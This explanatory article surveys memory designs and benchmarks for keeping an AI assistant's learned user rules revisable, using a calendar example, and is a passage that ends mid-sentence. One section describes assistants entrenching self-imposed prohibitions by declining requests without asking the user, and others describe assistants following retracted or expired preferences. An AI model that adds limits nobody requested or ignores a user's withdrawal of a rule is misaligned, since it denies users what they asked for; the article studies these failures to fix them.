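# Agent memory that keeps learned user rules provisional and revisable

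## What a learned user rule is and why it may need revising

Many AI assistants remember facts about their users between sessions, such as an address or a client's name. They also remember rules, which are standing preferences and constraints about how a user wants things done. Users state some rules outright, but often the assistant infers a rule from the user's behaviour or passing remarks and stores it for later use. These inferred rules are called learned rules. They save users from repeating themselves, but they may rest on very little evidence, and people change their minds. Researchers have therefore begun to design memories that keep learned rules provisional, so that an assistant can act on a rule and still revise it later.

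Suppose a calendar assistant stored the rule "no meetings before 10:00" after its user declined three meetings before that time. An overseas client now asks for a call at 9:00. If the rule is right, the assistant should offer the client a later time. But the rule may be wrong for this request in any of four ways, each of which needs a different fix.

| How the rule is wrong | What is true of the user | What the stored rule needs |
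|---|---|---|
| Mistaken inference | Has nothing against early meetings, and declined those three for unrelated reasons | Retraction: it was never right |
| Changed preference | Used to avoid early meetings, but now starts work at 8:00 | A newer rule that supersedes it: it was right in its time |
| Exception | Still avoids early meetings, but will make room for this client | No change |
| Boundary case | Has never considered overseas clients, for whom 9:00 may be the only shared hour | A decision from the user, and then a clearer limit on where the rule applies |

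Suppose the user takes the call. That fits all four rows (in the last, the user has just made up their mind), so the assistant can't tell from this alone whether to delete the rule, replace it, narrow it or leave it alone.

### The path of a rule through an assistant

A rule passes through four steps. First, the assistant observes the user declining an invitation, and the event goes into the raw log, the unsummarised history of what the user and the assistant said and did. A language model then reads some of the log and writes a record, a single entry in the memory store, in this case "no meetings before 10:00". When the client's request arrives, the software retrieves the records that seem relevant and adds them to the text that the model reads. Finally, the model acts with the rule in its input.

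None of this changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Without the record, the same model may well book the 9:00 call. A learned rule is therefore far easier to revise than anything the model picked up in training, since a person can read, edit or remove the record. But one badly worded sentence in the record can also steer every later session.

Errors can enter at each step. The log contains the three refusals but perhaps not the reasons for them. The model that writes the record may drop an important detail, such as the fact that all three invitations came from colleagues. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most memory systems make this worse by storing a claim without its evidence, so the agent can't tell a habit confirmed many times from a chance observation. Entries in such systems also lack a scope (when the rule should apply) and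 a status (whether it is still active). Overwriting an old entry erases the difference between a preference that changed and one that the user withdrew. If the system never overwrites entries, contradictory ones remain and the agent has to guess which is current.

The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose also keeps memory separate from the model. They train one model to write records for a separate agent whose weights stay frozen. Unlike the usual memory writer, theirs keeps no records between requests. Whenever the history or the request changes, it rereads as much of the log as fits and writes the memory again from scratch. A badly worded record therefore doesn't persist, but the evidence behind it stays in the log, and the same three refusals could easily produce the same rule next time.

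### Stated rules, facts and one-off instructions

If the user had typed "don't book me before 10:00", the assistant would hold a stated rule, in the user's own words. The assistant worded the learned version itself, and the three refusals fit other rules equally well, such as "no internal meetings before 10:00" or a rule that held only during one busy month. A complaint such as "not another 8:30" is evidence for a learned rule but is not a stated rule, because the user has given no instruction about future bookings.

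When a user states a rule directly, most of the risk of mistaken inference goes away, but the rule can still go out of date, has exceptions, and rarely settles every case. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt*, a paper on hiring online crowds to label data, that comprehensive labelling guidelines are often prohibitively difficult to create, even for concepts that look simple, and that workers then interpret the gaps differently. A user who writes a quick sentence about mornings is unlikely to be more thorough.

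The assistant can look up a fact such as the client's time zone, which doesn't depend on the user's wishes. A rule about whether the user will take calls at 9:00 depends only on those wishes, so the user is the only authority on it. However, the user's reason for a rule can depend on facts that change. If the user avoided early meetings because of a school run that has since ended, the reason for the rule is gone, but the assistant's record of the rule is unchanged.

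Some instructions apply only for a limited time. "Nothing before 10:00 tomorrow, my flight lands late" concerns one morning. If an agent stores it without the word "tomorrow", it becomes a standing preference that the user never expressed. Lu and colleagues describe an oat-milk order that their system records as applying to one delivery only, which preserves the exact quantity for that order without influencing later ones. Some choices also aren't about the user's own tastes. In another of their examples, a gift for a friend reveals little about what the giver likes.

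### Boundary cases and concept evolution

In three of the four situations in the table, the user already has a preference about the 9:00 call, and the assistant's record doesn't match it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this setup. At each interaction $t$, the user has a hidden preference state $M_t^*$, and the agent keeps an estimate of it, $\hat{M}_t$, in memory. The agent then takes an action $a_t$. The loss is 1 if $a_t$ differs from $a_t^*$, the best action given the user's true preferences, and 0 otherwise. The agent aims to keep the total loss small.

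A boundary case does not fit the picture, because $a_t^*$ may not exist yet. The user has never thought about overseas clients, so searching the log further will not reveal their opinion. The assistant can predict, perhaps quite well, what the user would decide, but the prediction cannot be right or wrong until the user decides. The model in *HabitusMem* accommodates this case better, because it allows a request to change the user's preference state as well as reveal it.

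People often settle what they mean only when they meet a hard case. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues introduced the term "concept evolution" for this in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). They studied people who label data to train machine-learning systems, for example by sorting web pages into those about travel and those about anything else. The labeller's idea of "about travel" shifts as unusual pages turn up, so early labels no longer agree with later ones. *Machine Teaching* (2017), which credits Kulesza and colleagues with the idea, describes the target notion as being "defined and refined over time".

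*Better Machine Learning Through Data*, a conference talk (Amershi, 2016), reports a study of how common this is. Nine machine-learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels matched their first 81.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so each expert changed about 37 labels on average. Some of these changes were presumably careless, but careless slips should go from yes to no about as often as from no to yes. For six of the nine experts, a statistical test of symmetry found a significant imbalance. This suggests that the concept itself shifted, though the sample is small and the test cannot show why any expert's labels changed.

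The researchers' remedy is structured labelling. Ordinary labelling tools offer only fixed categories, a problem Amershi illustrates with the question "Is this a cat?", asked of someone who has just come across a lion and a cat poster. With structured labelling, the person can make groups inside "cat" and "not cat", tag them ("lions", "cat posters"), and later move, merge or split them. Someone who changes their mind about lions can then move them all together. An assisted version also recommends groups and shows similar items. People who had these tools revised their labels significantly more often than people with the ordinary tool, labelled more consistently, and preferred working this way. The revisions may have improved consistency by bringing old decisions into line with a concept that had since become clearer.

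Labelling pages differs from managing a calendar, and none of the nine experts was expressing a personal preference. But users, like those experts, can apply a category carefully for weeks without having decided exactly what it covers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) later found much the same among people who grade language model outputs. They revise their criteria as they grade, which the paper calls "criteria drift", so their earlier grades may need a second look.

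One such decision may not apply to other cases. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar drift among domain experts and lay users, but questions how much of it is a real change of criteria and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs shown. Similarly, a user who says yes to the 9:00 call may be deciding about overseas clients in general, or only about this client, whose contract is up for renewal. If the assistant then stores "overseas clients may book from 9:00", it is making a new inference from a single case and could be wrong again.

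The system can also influence what its user wants. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on people who teach learning systems, describes students who trained a program to turn gestures into music. Some of them changed their goals to suit what the program could learn. The stored rule could have a similar effect. If it began as a mistaken inference but keeps the user's early mornings free for a year, the user may come to depend on them, and the rule would then be true.

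Once the user has clarified a rule, the agent can settle some later cases without asking again. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) presents a method for doing this when someone revises a definition. The method separates the affected cases that the new wording settles automatically from those that remain ambiguous, and it asks a person about only a selection of the ambiguous ones. For example, if the user decides that overseas clients may have calls at 9:00, the rule covers a client in Singapore, but it doesn't settle whether a colleague posted to Singapore may have one too.

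### Asking too often and silently applying a wrong rule

An assistant that treats every stored rule as doubtful will keep interrupting. Amershi and colleagues report a study by Cakmak and others in which people taught a robot by example while it constantly asked them questions. Participants found this annoying and unbalanced. Some said they began to "turn their brain off" or lost track of what they were teaching, which is worse than annoyance because a question is only useful if the person thinks about the answer. Guillory and Bilmes saw a similar reaction to a film recommender. The problem seems to be the constant questioning rather than the questions themselves, since people preferred the robot when it asked only occasionally, and it learned just as fast. They most liked the version that waited for them to invite questions.

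The opposite failure is to apply a wrong rule without asking. Liang and colleagues distinguish "known uncertainty", where the assistant has nothing relevant in memory and the gap can prompt it to ask, from being "confidently wrong", where its memory contains a clear but false answer and so nothing prompts it to ask. In their example, an agent asks a user called Kate which drink she likes, learns that it is Coke, and serves her Coke the next day, when she is sleepy and would rather have tea. She corrects it, and the day after it serves tea, but by then she wants coffee. Both times, the agent followed a record that was accurate when the agent wrote it.

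They also prove a result about each condition. If a fixed share of $T$ interactions is ambiguous, an agent that never asks before acting makes errors in proportion to $T$. If the agent does ask first, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among $m$ answers, then $k$ questions reduce the chance of error on an ambiguous request to the order of $m^{-k}$. In the other condition, nothing looks ambiguous but the user's preferences change up to $K$ times. An agent that learns nothing from corrections after it acts again makes errors in proportion to $T$, because what it sees before acting is the same whether or not the preferences have changed. An agent that updates its memory at the first error after each change makes only about $K$ errors.

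These bounds count only wrong actions, not questions, so they leave out the annoyance that questions caused the robot's teachers. The second result also depends on the user seeing the mistake and correcting it. Kate can see the mistake because the wrong drink is in her hand. But if the calendar assistant declines the 9:00 call and the client goes elsewhere, the user may never learn that there was anything to correct.

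## How outdated and mistaken rules stay in force

An assistant can recover from a wrong rule if something soon prompts it to revise the rule. Often nothing does, and the rule stays in force for months, a process called entrenchment. Entrenchment can begin when the assistant writes, retrieves or acts on a record, and researchers have measured failures at each of these points. The assistant's own actions can also entrench a rule by keeping contrary evidence from arising, but this effect is much harder to measure.

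### Old and new records side by side

Suppose the calendar user once avoided early meetings but now starts work at 8:00, and mentions in passing, "I'm at my desk by eight these days." An append-only memory store, the simplest kind, adds new records and never changes old ones, so it would save the remark and leave "no meetings before 10:00" in place. *the agent that remembers what you took back* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, explains that this is the natural default because adding a record takes one database call and can't conflict with anything. To withdraw the old rule, the software must first find it, using a search that developers have to design. That search isn't trivial here because the remark doesn't mention meetings.

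The software could instead have a model rewrite the memory at every update, so that only one version remains. But rewriting can damage good records. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Zhang gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and had it distil them into written lessons that it kept revising. The model then failed on 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory. The memory held lessons about tasks rather than rules about a user, but rewriting could also lose a correction that a user mentioned only once.

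Even if both records survive, the software may retrieve only the old rule. Many systems rank records by how close their meaning is to the request, which doesn't show whether a record still applies. A client's request for a 9:00 meeting is closer in meaning to "no meetings before 10:00" than to a remark about a desk.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one of its five tasks, a simulated user expresses a preference, later replaces it, and then asks a question that depends on the current one. The dialogues last only about ten turns, so there is little history to search. The researchers tested seven memory systems with two language models. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the LightMem system retrieved only the old preference in 71% of cases, and the model answered 12% of those correctly.

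### Following the old preference with the new one in view

Retrieving the new preference along with the old one doesn't solve the problem. With the same small model, the A-Mem system retrieved both versions in 98.6% of cases, yet only 24% of those answers were correct. When Mem0, another memory system, retrieved only the updated preference, the model was right 53% of the time, compared with 26% when it retrieved both. The two groups contain different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this large gap.

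These figures show that the newer preference was in the model's input, but not whether the model identified it as newer. The model may have got the order wrong, or it may have identified the order correctly and still followed the older preference. Clearer dates might fix the first error but would do little about the second.

A stronger model relies on outdated preferences less often, but a poor memory system can undo most of that improvement. When Xiang and colleagues gave the models the whole dialogue without a memory system, Qwen3-8B relied on the outdated preference in 56% of its answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, did so in 16%. Mem0 raised DeepSeek's rate to 41% and LightMem raised it to 49%, while the other five systems raised it to between 22% and 25%.

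The benchmark also covers rules that are still valid but don't fit the case. In one example, a user normally wants the cheapest way to travel but is now travelling with tired parents and has to consider knee pain. Qwen3-8B still applied such a preference in more than half of cases when using two of the memory systems, compared with 25% when it read the whole dialogue. With DeepSeek, the rate was between 15% and 22% for all seven systems, close to the 17% for the whole dialogue.

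A general warning in the prompt is a poor remedy because it makes the model less likely to rely on any record, including the ones that still hold. When the researchers told DeepSeek to use memory only when appropriate, its average performance over the five tasks rose by 5.2% when it had the whole dialogue, but fell slightly with each of the three memory systems they tried. Answers that should have used the user's preferences got worse by 13% to 21%. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made it worse at choosing between old and new preferences in every setting.

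### How often assistants act on expired preferences

Ten-turn dialogues are short compared with the histories a real assistant would build up. The benchmark *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) used much longer histories and stronger models. It drew on an earlier dataset built from real social media activity logs. To protect privacy, that dataset had pooled the logs of about ten people with similar interests at a time and resampled each pool into synthetic users. *PersonaMem-v3* took 200 of these users, each with 30 days of activity and on average more than 4,000 events, most of them posts the user had skipped. GPT-5.5 then inferred preferences from repeated behaviour and wrote matching messages, chatbot sessions and calendar entries.

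In one of the tests, the assistant answers a question after a user's short-term interest has ended, for instance when the user has finished planning a cruise or shipping a car. A judge model scores the answer and records whether it relied on the expired interest.

| System | What the model works from | Score | Answers that used the expired preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with textual memory | A running note about the user, which the model edits as it reads the history | 79.9% | 25.7% |
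| GPT-5.5 with Mem0 | Short dated facts, retrieved by similarity to the request | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| Agentic search (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Files of the raw history, which the agent searches for itself | 64.6% to 66.0% | 37% to 40% |

Even the best system used an expired preference in about a quarter of its answers. Each system's two figures add up to more than 100%, so some answers that used an expired preference probably still earned credit.

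Mem0's facts carry dates, but expired preferences still got into the answers. Jiang and colleagues describe the retrieved facts as "too sticky after expiry". A retrieved fact can be on topic, and true when the system stored it, while a later reversal sits in a record that the search didn't return. The search agents could reach the whole log, but had trouble determining whether the evidence they found should still guide the answer.

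The running note may have done better because the model updates it in time order and can drop an interest once it fades. But this forgetting hurt GPT-5.5 on a task that involved finding a half-remembered post, where it scored 6.2% with its note and 48.8% with the full history. The systems also differ in how much text the model reads and how that text is laid out, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Presentation, Not Mechanism*, warn that memory evaluations often change the mechanism and the presentation together.

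A two-week interest in cruises is also closer to a one-off instruction, which an assistant should never store as permanent, than to a rule. Each synthetic user combines several people's logs, so some apparent changes of interest may come from the mixing. The same data suggest why users let assistants rely on old records. Of 1,554 interests that the researchers traced over time, later behaviour reinforced 77%, and only 13% faded. If rules last about as well as these interests, a record is usually right, and a user who has seen it work many times has little reason to check it.

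### When a stale memory is worse than none

Neither benchmark tests changed preferences on an assistant with no memory, so neither can show whether a stale record is worse than no record. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison, but its main test is about tools, not users. An agent chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks, divided into four phases of 40. In the third phase, the full reversal, the tool that used to work is replaced by another without announcement. The researchers ran 50 random versions of this sequence.

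TEPA, their own method, files each observation under a key, which identifies what the observation is about, together with a value, the current claim. Two records conflict if they share a key but have different values. For each record the software counts supporting observations $s$ and contradicting ones $f$, and estimates how likely the record is to hold as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

It withdraws a record if $q$ drops below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the record's recent success rate drops below 0.34. The withdrawn record goes into an archive, where the agent no longer retrieves it but a person can still inspect it.

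The table gives the share of tasks each kind of store got right. The first three rows cover only the full reversal. "Last write wins" means the store keeps only the latest value saved for each key.

| Test | No memory | Append-only | Last write wins | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools, simulated | 30.9% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Choosing tools, with real files | 29.8% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
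| User preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | not given | 87.2% |
| Facts stated outright | not given | 58.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

After the reversal, the agent with append-only memory succeeded about a third less often than the agent with no memory. Zhou and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens. The store gives the model a stale record with probability $\xi$, and the model then follows it with probability $\eta$. The append-only store therefore causes at least $\xi\eta$ more errors per task than a store that has withdrawn the stale record and kept the current one. If $b$ is the benefit from the store's still valid records, memory is worse than none when $\xi\eta > b$.

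The share of outdated answers in *MemSyco-Bench* is roughly this product. That share was about 0.65 for A-Mem with Qwen3-8B, so the valid records would have to be extremely useful to make up for the stale ones on questions about changed preferences. Better retrieval lowers $\xi$, a better model lowers $\eta$, and withdrawing the stale record reduces the product to zero.

The row on user preferences matters most here, and it shows less benefit from memory than the tool tests do. The agent without memory did well, presumably because the user's latest feedback was in the current session and the agent could follow it. The figure for TEPA comes from a variant that tries out each candidate record on other tasks before using it, which a calendar assistant could hardly do without booking meetings. Over all four phases, this variant's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the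 agent without memory. Memory had almost nothing to add in this test, so a store could at best avoid doing harm.

Fixed programs, not a language model, made the choices in the tool and preference tests, so the append-only results show what happens when an agent obeys whatever it retrieves. A language model might sometimes discount an old record. TEPA also needs correct keys. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys in the simulated tool test, its success rate fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. The remark "I'm at my desk by eight these days" would share a key with the meeting rule only if an earlier step had identified that one is relevant to the other.

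Memory can also do harm when no preference has changed. Xiang and colleagues asked factual questions where the user's history suggested a wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. All seven memory systems made both models tested less accurate than with no memory, and DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 74% to between 56% and 63%.

Memory did better in tests where the answer depends on the user's history. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven memory systems on three benchmarks with three language models, and every system beat the same model with no history. But most scored lower than a much simpler method, which searches the raw log and gives the model the matching passages. On questions about user preferences, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 28.5% with no history, between 38.2% and 45.9% with the memory systems, and 48.4% with two rounds of plain search.

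The "tax" in the title is the set of questions that plain search gets right but a memory system gets wrong. He and colleagues trace it to how memory systems process the log. These systems may drop a piece of evidence, split it across several records, mix it with unrelated material or reword it so that it no longer matches the question. A user's correction is also evidence and can be mishandled in the same ways, though the study did not test stale preferences.

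### When applying a rule removes the evidence against it

In almost all these tests, evidence of the change was available and the system failed to use it. An assistant that follows a rule to avoid something can prevent such evidence from arising at all. Suppose the assistant mistakenly inferred the rule "no meetings before 10:00". A client asks for 9:00, the assistant offers 11:00 instead, and the client accepts. The user would have agreed to 9:00, which would have contradicted the rule, but the assistant never asked. The user sees only an ordinary meeting at 11:00, and the log now shows one more early morning without a meeting. The assistant then handles the next request for 9:00 in the same way.

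A confidence score doesn't break this loop. Under TEPA's formula, three refusals by the user and no contradictions give $q = 4/5$. Suppose the assistant then declines twenty more requests by itself. If the software doesn't count these refusals, $q$ stays at 0.8 indefinitely. If it counts them as support, $q$ rises to $24/25$, or 0.96, although the user made none of those decisions. It would then take 56 contradictions to bring $q$ below 0.3, instead of nine. TEPA's check on recent outcomes would react much sooner, but it also needs contradictions, and the assistant is preventing them.

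Rereading the raw log at each request, as Lu and colleagues' system does, also doesn't help unless the log shows who declined each meeting. Without that information, a model will see that 23 early meetings were declined and infer the same rule, now with seemingly overwhelming support.

Mistaken permissions tend to get corrected because acting on them exposes the error. If the assistant wrongly believes that its user likes early meetings, it books one, and the user sees it in the calendar and complains. Mistaken prohibitions mostly don't produce such evidence, so a store that learns only from what happens will probably fill up gradually with prohibitions that nobody wants.

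Zhou and colleagues' experiments with a "last write wins" store produced something close to this loop. In the tool tests, the store saved only successful choices. After the reversal, the agent followed the saved record and chose the old tool, which failed. With no success to save, the record stayed the same, and the store did exactly as badly as the append-only one. On stated facts, where the new value arrives whatever the agent does, the same store matched TEPA. Replacing an old value with a new one therefore works well as long as the agent doesn't have to act against the old value to discover the new one.

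The calendar is a harder case than the tool test because everything appears to have worked when the assistant moves a client to 11:00. A tool failure at least gives the agent a signal that something is wrong, even if its memory store doesn't use that signal.

*PersonaMem-v3* and *MemSyco-Bench* can't capture this entrenchment, because their histories are complete before the assistant does anything, so evidence of the new preference is there however the assistant behaves. The benchmarks may therefore make entrenchment look milder than it is. But they may also exaggerate it, since a simulated user never gets annoyed, opens the settings and deletes the rule. Their rates of outdated answers are useful for comparing systems on the same questions, but they are not estimates of how often an assistant in daily use follows a rule that no longer suits its user.

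Evidence from daily use is mostly anecdotal. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (November 2026), Illingworth describes his own experience. He had told the AI tool that gathers his reading to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies, and the tool filtered it out for months. It reported no error because it was doing exactly what he had asked, so the only sign of the problem was the missing papers.

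This is one person's story about a stated rule that he wrote himself, so it can't show how common the problem is or how learned rules behave. Unlike in the calendar example, though, evidence against the rule was reaching Illingworth by another route, since colleagues kept emailing him papers that his own tool should have found. He took this as a sign of how well connected he was, and discovered the cause only when he thought to read the memory file.

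## Recording the evidence, confidence and scope of a rule

A memory file like Illingworth's shows the user which rules the assistant follows. But a line such as "no meetings before 10:00" leaves out the evidence, scope and status needed to judge how far to trust it. Lu and colleagues' system, HabitusMem, records these details next to each rule. In their experiments, how much the details helped depended heavily on whether the agent took them into account.

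### The four fields of a record

A HabitusMem record is one line of text with four fields. The claim is a fact, preference or constraint about the user. The evidence field cites the observations behind the claim, and the scope field gives the situations in which the claim should guide the assistant. The status field marks the claim as active, superseded or retracted. After the three refusals, the calendar rule might look like this:

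> Avoids meetings before 10:00 | evidence: declined three invitations (messages 12, 31 and 44), gave no reasons | scope: invitations from colleagues | status: active

An agent that reads this line has good reason to check with the user before turning away an overseas client, because three refusals without reasons are weak evidence and the scope doesn't include clients. If the user later asks for meetings from 8:00, the agent keeps the old line, changes its status to "superseded", and adds a new active line.

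Lu and colleagues use "retracted" only for a preference that the user asked the assistant to stop using, which may still be true. They have no mark for an inference that was wrong from the start. They may not need one, because their writer generates the memory from scratch for each request, so a claim that the log no longer supports should not appear. A store that keeps its records would need such a mark, and probably another for a contested rule, which some evidence supports and some contradicts.

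### How the belief should change

The records follow from a standard method for tracking something hidden that changes over time. Let $s$ be a possible state of the user's preferences and $o_t$ what the assistant observes at interaction $t$. The belief $b_t(s)$ is the probability of that state, given the whole history so far. Lu and colleagues write the update for a continuous range of states. For a finite list of states it becomes

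$$b_t(s) \propto P(o_t \mid s) \sum_{r} P(r \to s)\, b_{t-1}(r).$$

The sum runs over every state $r$ that the user may have been in before. It adjusts the previous belief for the chance that the user has changed since. The factor in front of the sum weights each state by how well it predicts the new observation. The sign $\propto$ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user either minds early meetings or doesn't, and that the assistant is 80% sure that they do. If users switch in either direction with a 5% chance per month, then after a month without evidence the belief is $0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.77$. Now the user mentions being at their desk by eight. Say that someone who minds early meetings has a 10% chance of making such a remark and someone who doesn't has a 40% chance. The belief falls to

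$$\frac{0.77 \times 0.10}{0.77 \times 0.10 + 0.23 \times 0.40} \approx 0.46.$$

A remark that doesn't mention meetings has taken the assistant from fairly sure to undecided, which would be a sensible moment to ask.

HabitusMem does not calculate these numbers. Exact inference over natural-language conversations is intractable, so Lu and colleagues use the equation only as a guide to what a record should contain. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, to write records by imitating reference memories, including examples where new messages replace or retract earlier claims.

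The equation also helps explain why the system can do without stored records. The belief depends only on the history, so in principle the assistant reaches the same belief whether it updates an old one step by step or works from the full log at once. In practice, a model that keeps revising its own notes can damage them, as Zhang's puzzle experiment showed, and rereading the original messages avoids this.

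Another advantage of writing the memory late is that the writer already has the request. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a history of two coin flips, a memory with room for only one, and a request for either flip. A writer that has the request can store the requested flip and never cause an error, but without the request, any way of using the memory causes an error at least a quarter of the time.

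However, each new request needs another pass over the log. In the tests, the writer typically read about 7,100 tokens (word fragments) and wrote about 440, and 5,000 requests took roughly 24 hours on one GPU, or 17 seconds each. The log also becomes too long for the writer to read in full. In one of the two benchmarks, the writer saw only the first 32,000 characters of each history, about a quarter of a typical one. A calendar assistant with the same cut-off would read the three old refusals and miss the recent remark about the desk.

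With this design, a correction to the assistant has to go into the part of the log that the writer reads, because if a line is only deleted, the writer can produce it again at the next request.

### Results on PersonaMem-v2 and VitaBench 2.0

Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on two benchmarks. One of them, PersonaMem-v2, tests whether an assistant can use a long chat history to personalise its answers. They used its 5,000 test questions in multiple-choice form. Some of these questions depend on a changed preference or on a request to forget one. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that they love modernist architecture more than colonial styles, and later asks for buildings to study before a renovation. Of the four options, only the correct one doesn't appeal to the forgotten preference.

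The other benchmark, *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests actions. It has 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. An agent uses tools to order deliveries, arrange purchases in shops and book travel. It has to infer the preferences from conversations and from logs of browsing, orders and reviews, which also contain plenty of irrelevant behaviour. Between tasks, some preferences appear, disappear or change.

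When agents received the true preferences directly, DeepSeek and Claude models scored 52.7 and 51.2 out of 100, and most other model families scored below 50. A perfect memory would therefore leave about half of these tasks unsolved. Agents had even more trouble when they had to notice that information was missing. Claude models averaged 46.0 on ordinary personalised tasks but 27.4 on tasks that required them to ask the user or look something up first.

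Lu and colleagues ran each VitaBench task four times. The share of tasks the agent completes all four times matters when an assistant spends money, because a user wants the right order every time. The table gives results with two agents, Qwen3.5-397B first and DeepSeek-V4-Flash second.

| What the agent receives | PersonaMem-v2, correct answers | VitaBench 2.0, average score | VitaBench 2.0, success in all four trials |
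|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% / 26.3% | 9.0% / 8.3% | 1.8% / 1.3% |
| Full history | 56.9% / 52.2% | 33.8% / 31.2% | 13.0% / 11.0% |
| Records in plain text | 52.4% / 46.5% | 32.5% / 33.2% | 17.3% / 13.6% |
| HabitusMem records | 53.7% / 48.4% | 32.9% / 35.7% | 13.1% / 12.8% |

On PersonaMem-v2, HabitusMem beat the strongest of five other compact memory systems by 4.8 and 4.6 points. Agents with the full history scored higher but read about 62 times as much text. Part of HabitusMem's lead may come from training on this benchmark's own training questions and annotated preferences, an advantage that a simple search of the log doesn't have. On VitaBench, for which HabitusMem's writer had no special training, the lead in average score was 1.5 points with Qwen and 4.1 with DeepSeek.

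Showing the trained writer the request improved the answers more than any other part of the design. When the writer couldn't see the request, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell to 40% with Qwen and 34% with DeepSeek, below Qwen's accuracy without any memory.

The plain-text row shows how much the fields contribute. Lu and colleagues trained another writer on the same examples with the evidence, scope and status fields removed, leaving only the claims. The full records scored just 1.3 and 1.9 points higher on PersonaMem-v2. On VitaBench, agents succeeded in all four trials more often with the plain-text records, by about four points with Qwen and one with DeepSeek.

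The VitaBench result is weak evidence against the fields, because the all-four rate is very unstable. Lu and colleagues trained each writer only once. When they changed only how often each kind of training example was repeated, the rate with Qwen ranged from 13% to 24%. With DeepSeek, none of the VitaBench differences between full and plain records was statistically significant.

The small gain on PersonaMem-v2 is also hard to interpret, because a claim's wording can itself include a mark. Some of the plain-text training examples still included a sentence saying that the user had asked for a preference to be forgotten. The comparison therefore tests the effect of using separate fields more than the effect of the information in them.

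### Marks that the agent ignores

To test the marks more directly, Lu and colleagues wrote 90 short cases about ten topics. The cases in each set have the same question and four options, and differ in only one detail of the history. The agent sees the memory but not the history. Every combination of writer and agent scored ten out of ten when a preference simply applied. The table shows the number of correct answers out of ten for the other cases.

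| What the history shows | HabitusMem, Qwen | HabitusMem, DeepSeek | Plain text, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference holds only with a partner, and the user is alone | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| A later preference replaced it | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| The user asked the assistant to forget it | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The user last bought the item as a gift | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is not very informative, because the user had mentioned liking the item before buying it for someone else. In one case, the user says they have started to enjoy jasmine tea and then buys some for their sister. Recommending jasmine tea is a reasonable answer, but the benchmark counts it as wrong.

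The other failures are more informative because the writer had recorded the condition or the request to forget in all ten cases of each kind. In eight cases out of ten, DeepSeek still applied the partner's preference when the user was alone, and both agents usually kept using preferences that the record marked as retracted. Ten cases are too few to show that 10 is better than 7, but they do show that a correct mark often has no effect.

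Ordinary software can read a separate status field, an advantage that none of these scores measure. A calendar assistant could use the field to remove every retracted rule from the model's input, so it would no longer rely on the model to handle the mark correctly. If the status were written in plain text, a program would first have to interpret the sentence. However, Lu and colleagues point out that showing the agent retracted preferences can help. In the architecture question, the agent needed to know what the user had withdrawn to recognise it in three differently worded options. An assistant deciding about a 9:00 call does not need the retracted rules for this purpose.

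### Words, a score or several candidates

HabitusMem records confidence in words, such as "declined three invitations, gave no reasons". A model can weigh that description against the current request, but a program can't easily compare it with a threshold. The description may also be wrong, because the training procedure checked the format of the records but not their truth.

A number is easier for a program to use. TEPA's score, for example, is 0.80 after three refusals, and a developer can have the assistant ask whenever the score is below 0.7. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Closing the Feedback Loop* that a single score discards the history needed to explain it. If confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.55, the system can't reconstruct which facts caused the drop or under what conditions.

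In the calendar example, suppose the user takes two 9:00 calls after the three refusals. The score falls from 0.80 to $4/7$, or about 0.57, and the rule becomes doubtful. If the log shows that all the refusals concerned colleagues and both calls were with overseas clients, there may be no real conflict. Two narrower rules, one for each group, would fit everything the user did, but nobody could find them from the score alone.

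Cui and colleagues instead give each rule an append-only evidence log. Each entry records one evaluation of the rule, including whether the rule helped or hurt and the conditions at the time. The system keeps the log after it stops using the rule, so it can avoid proposing the same rule again and can recognise when the old conditions return. A developer can still calculate a score from the log, but could not reconstruct the log from the score alone.

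In a test of the full system on forecasting share prices, the same accumulated experience made the agent worse than one with no experience when nothing curated the rules, and much better when the system curated them. This doesn't isolate the value of the evidence log, because the system also has other parts that choose between rules. The outcome of every market forecast also becomes known, whereas users rarely tell an assistant how its decisions turned out.

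An agent can also keep several explanations at once. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefMem, which files candidate conclusions under the attribute they describe, such as the user's attitude to early meetings. Each candidate has its own probability, and the agent sees the leading candidates together. For the three refusals, these might be "avoids all meetings before 10:00", "avoids internal meetings before 10:00" and "had a busy month". This suits learned rules well, because an agent that sees only the most probable explanation has little reason to test the others.

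When a new observation supports a candidate with probability $p$, BeliefMem updates it with a rule called noisy-OR:

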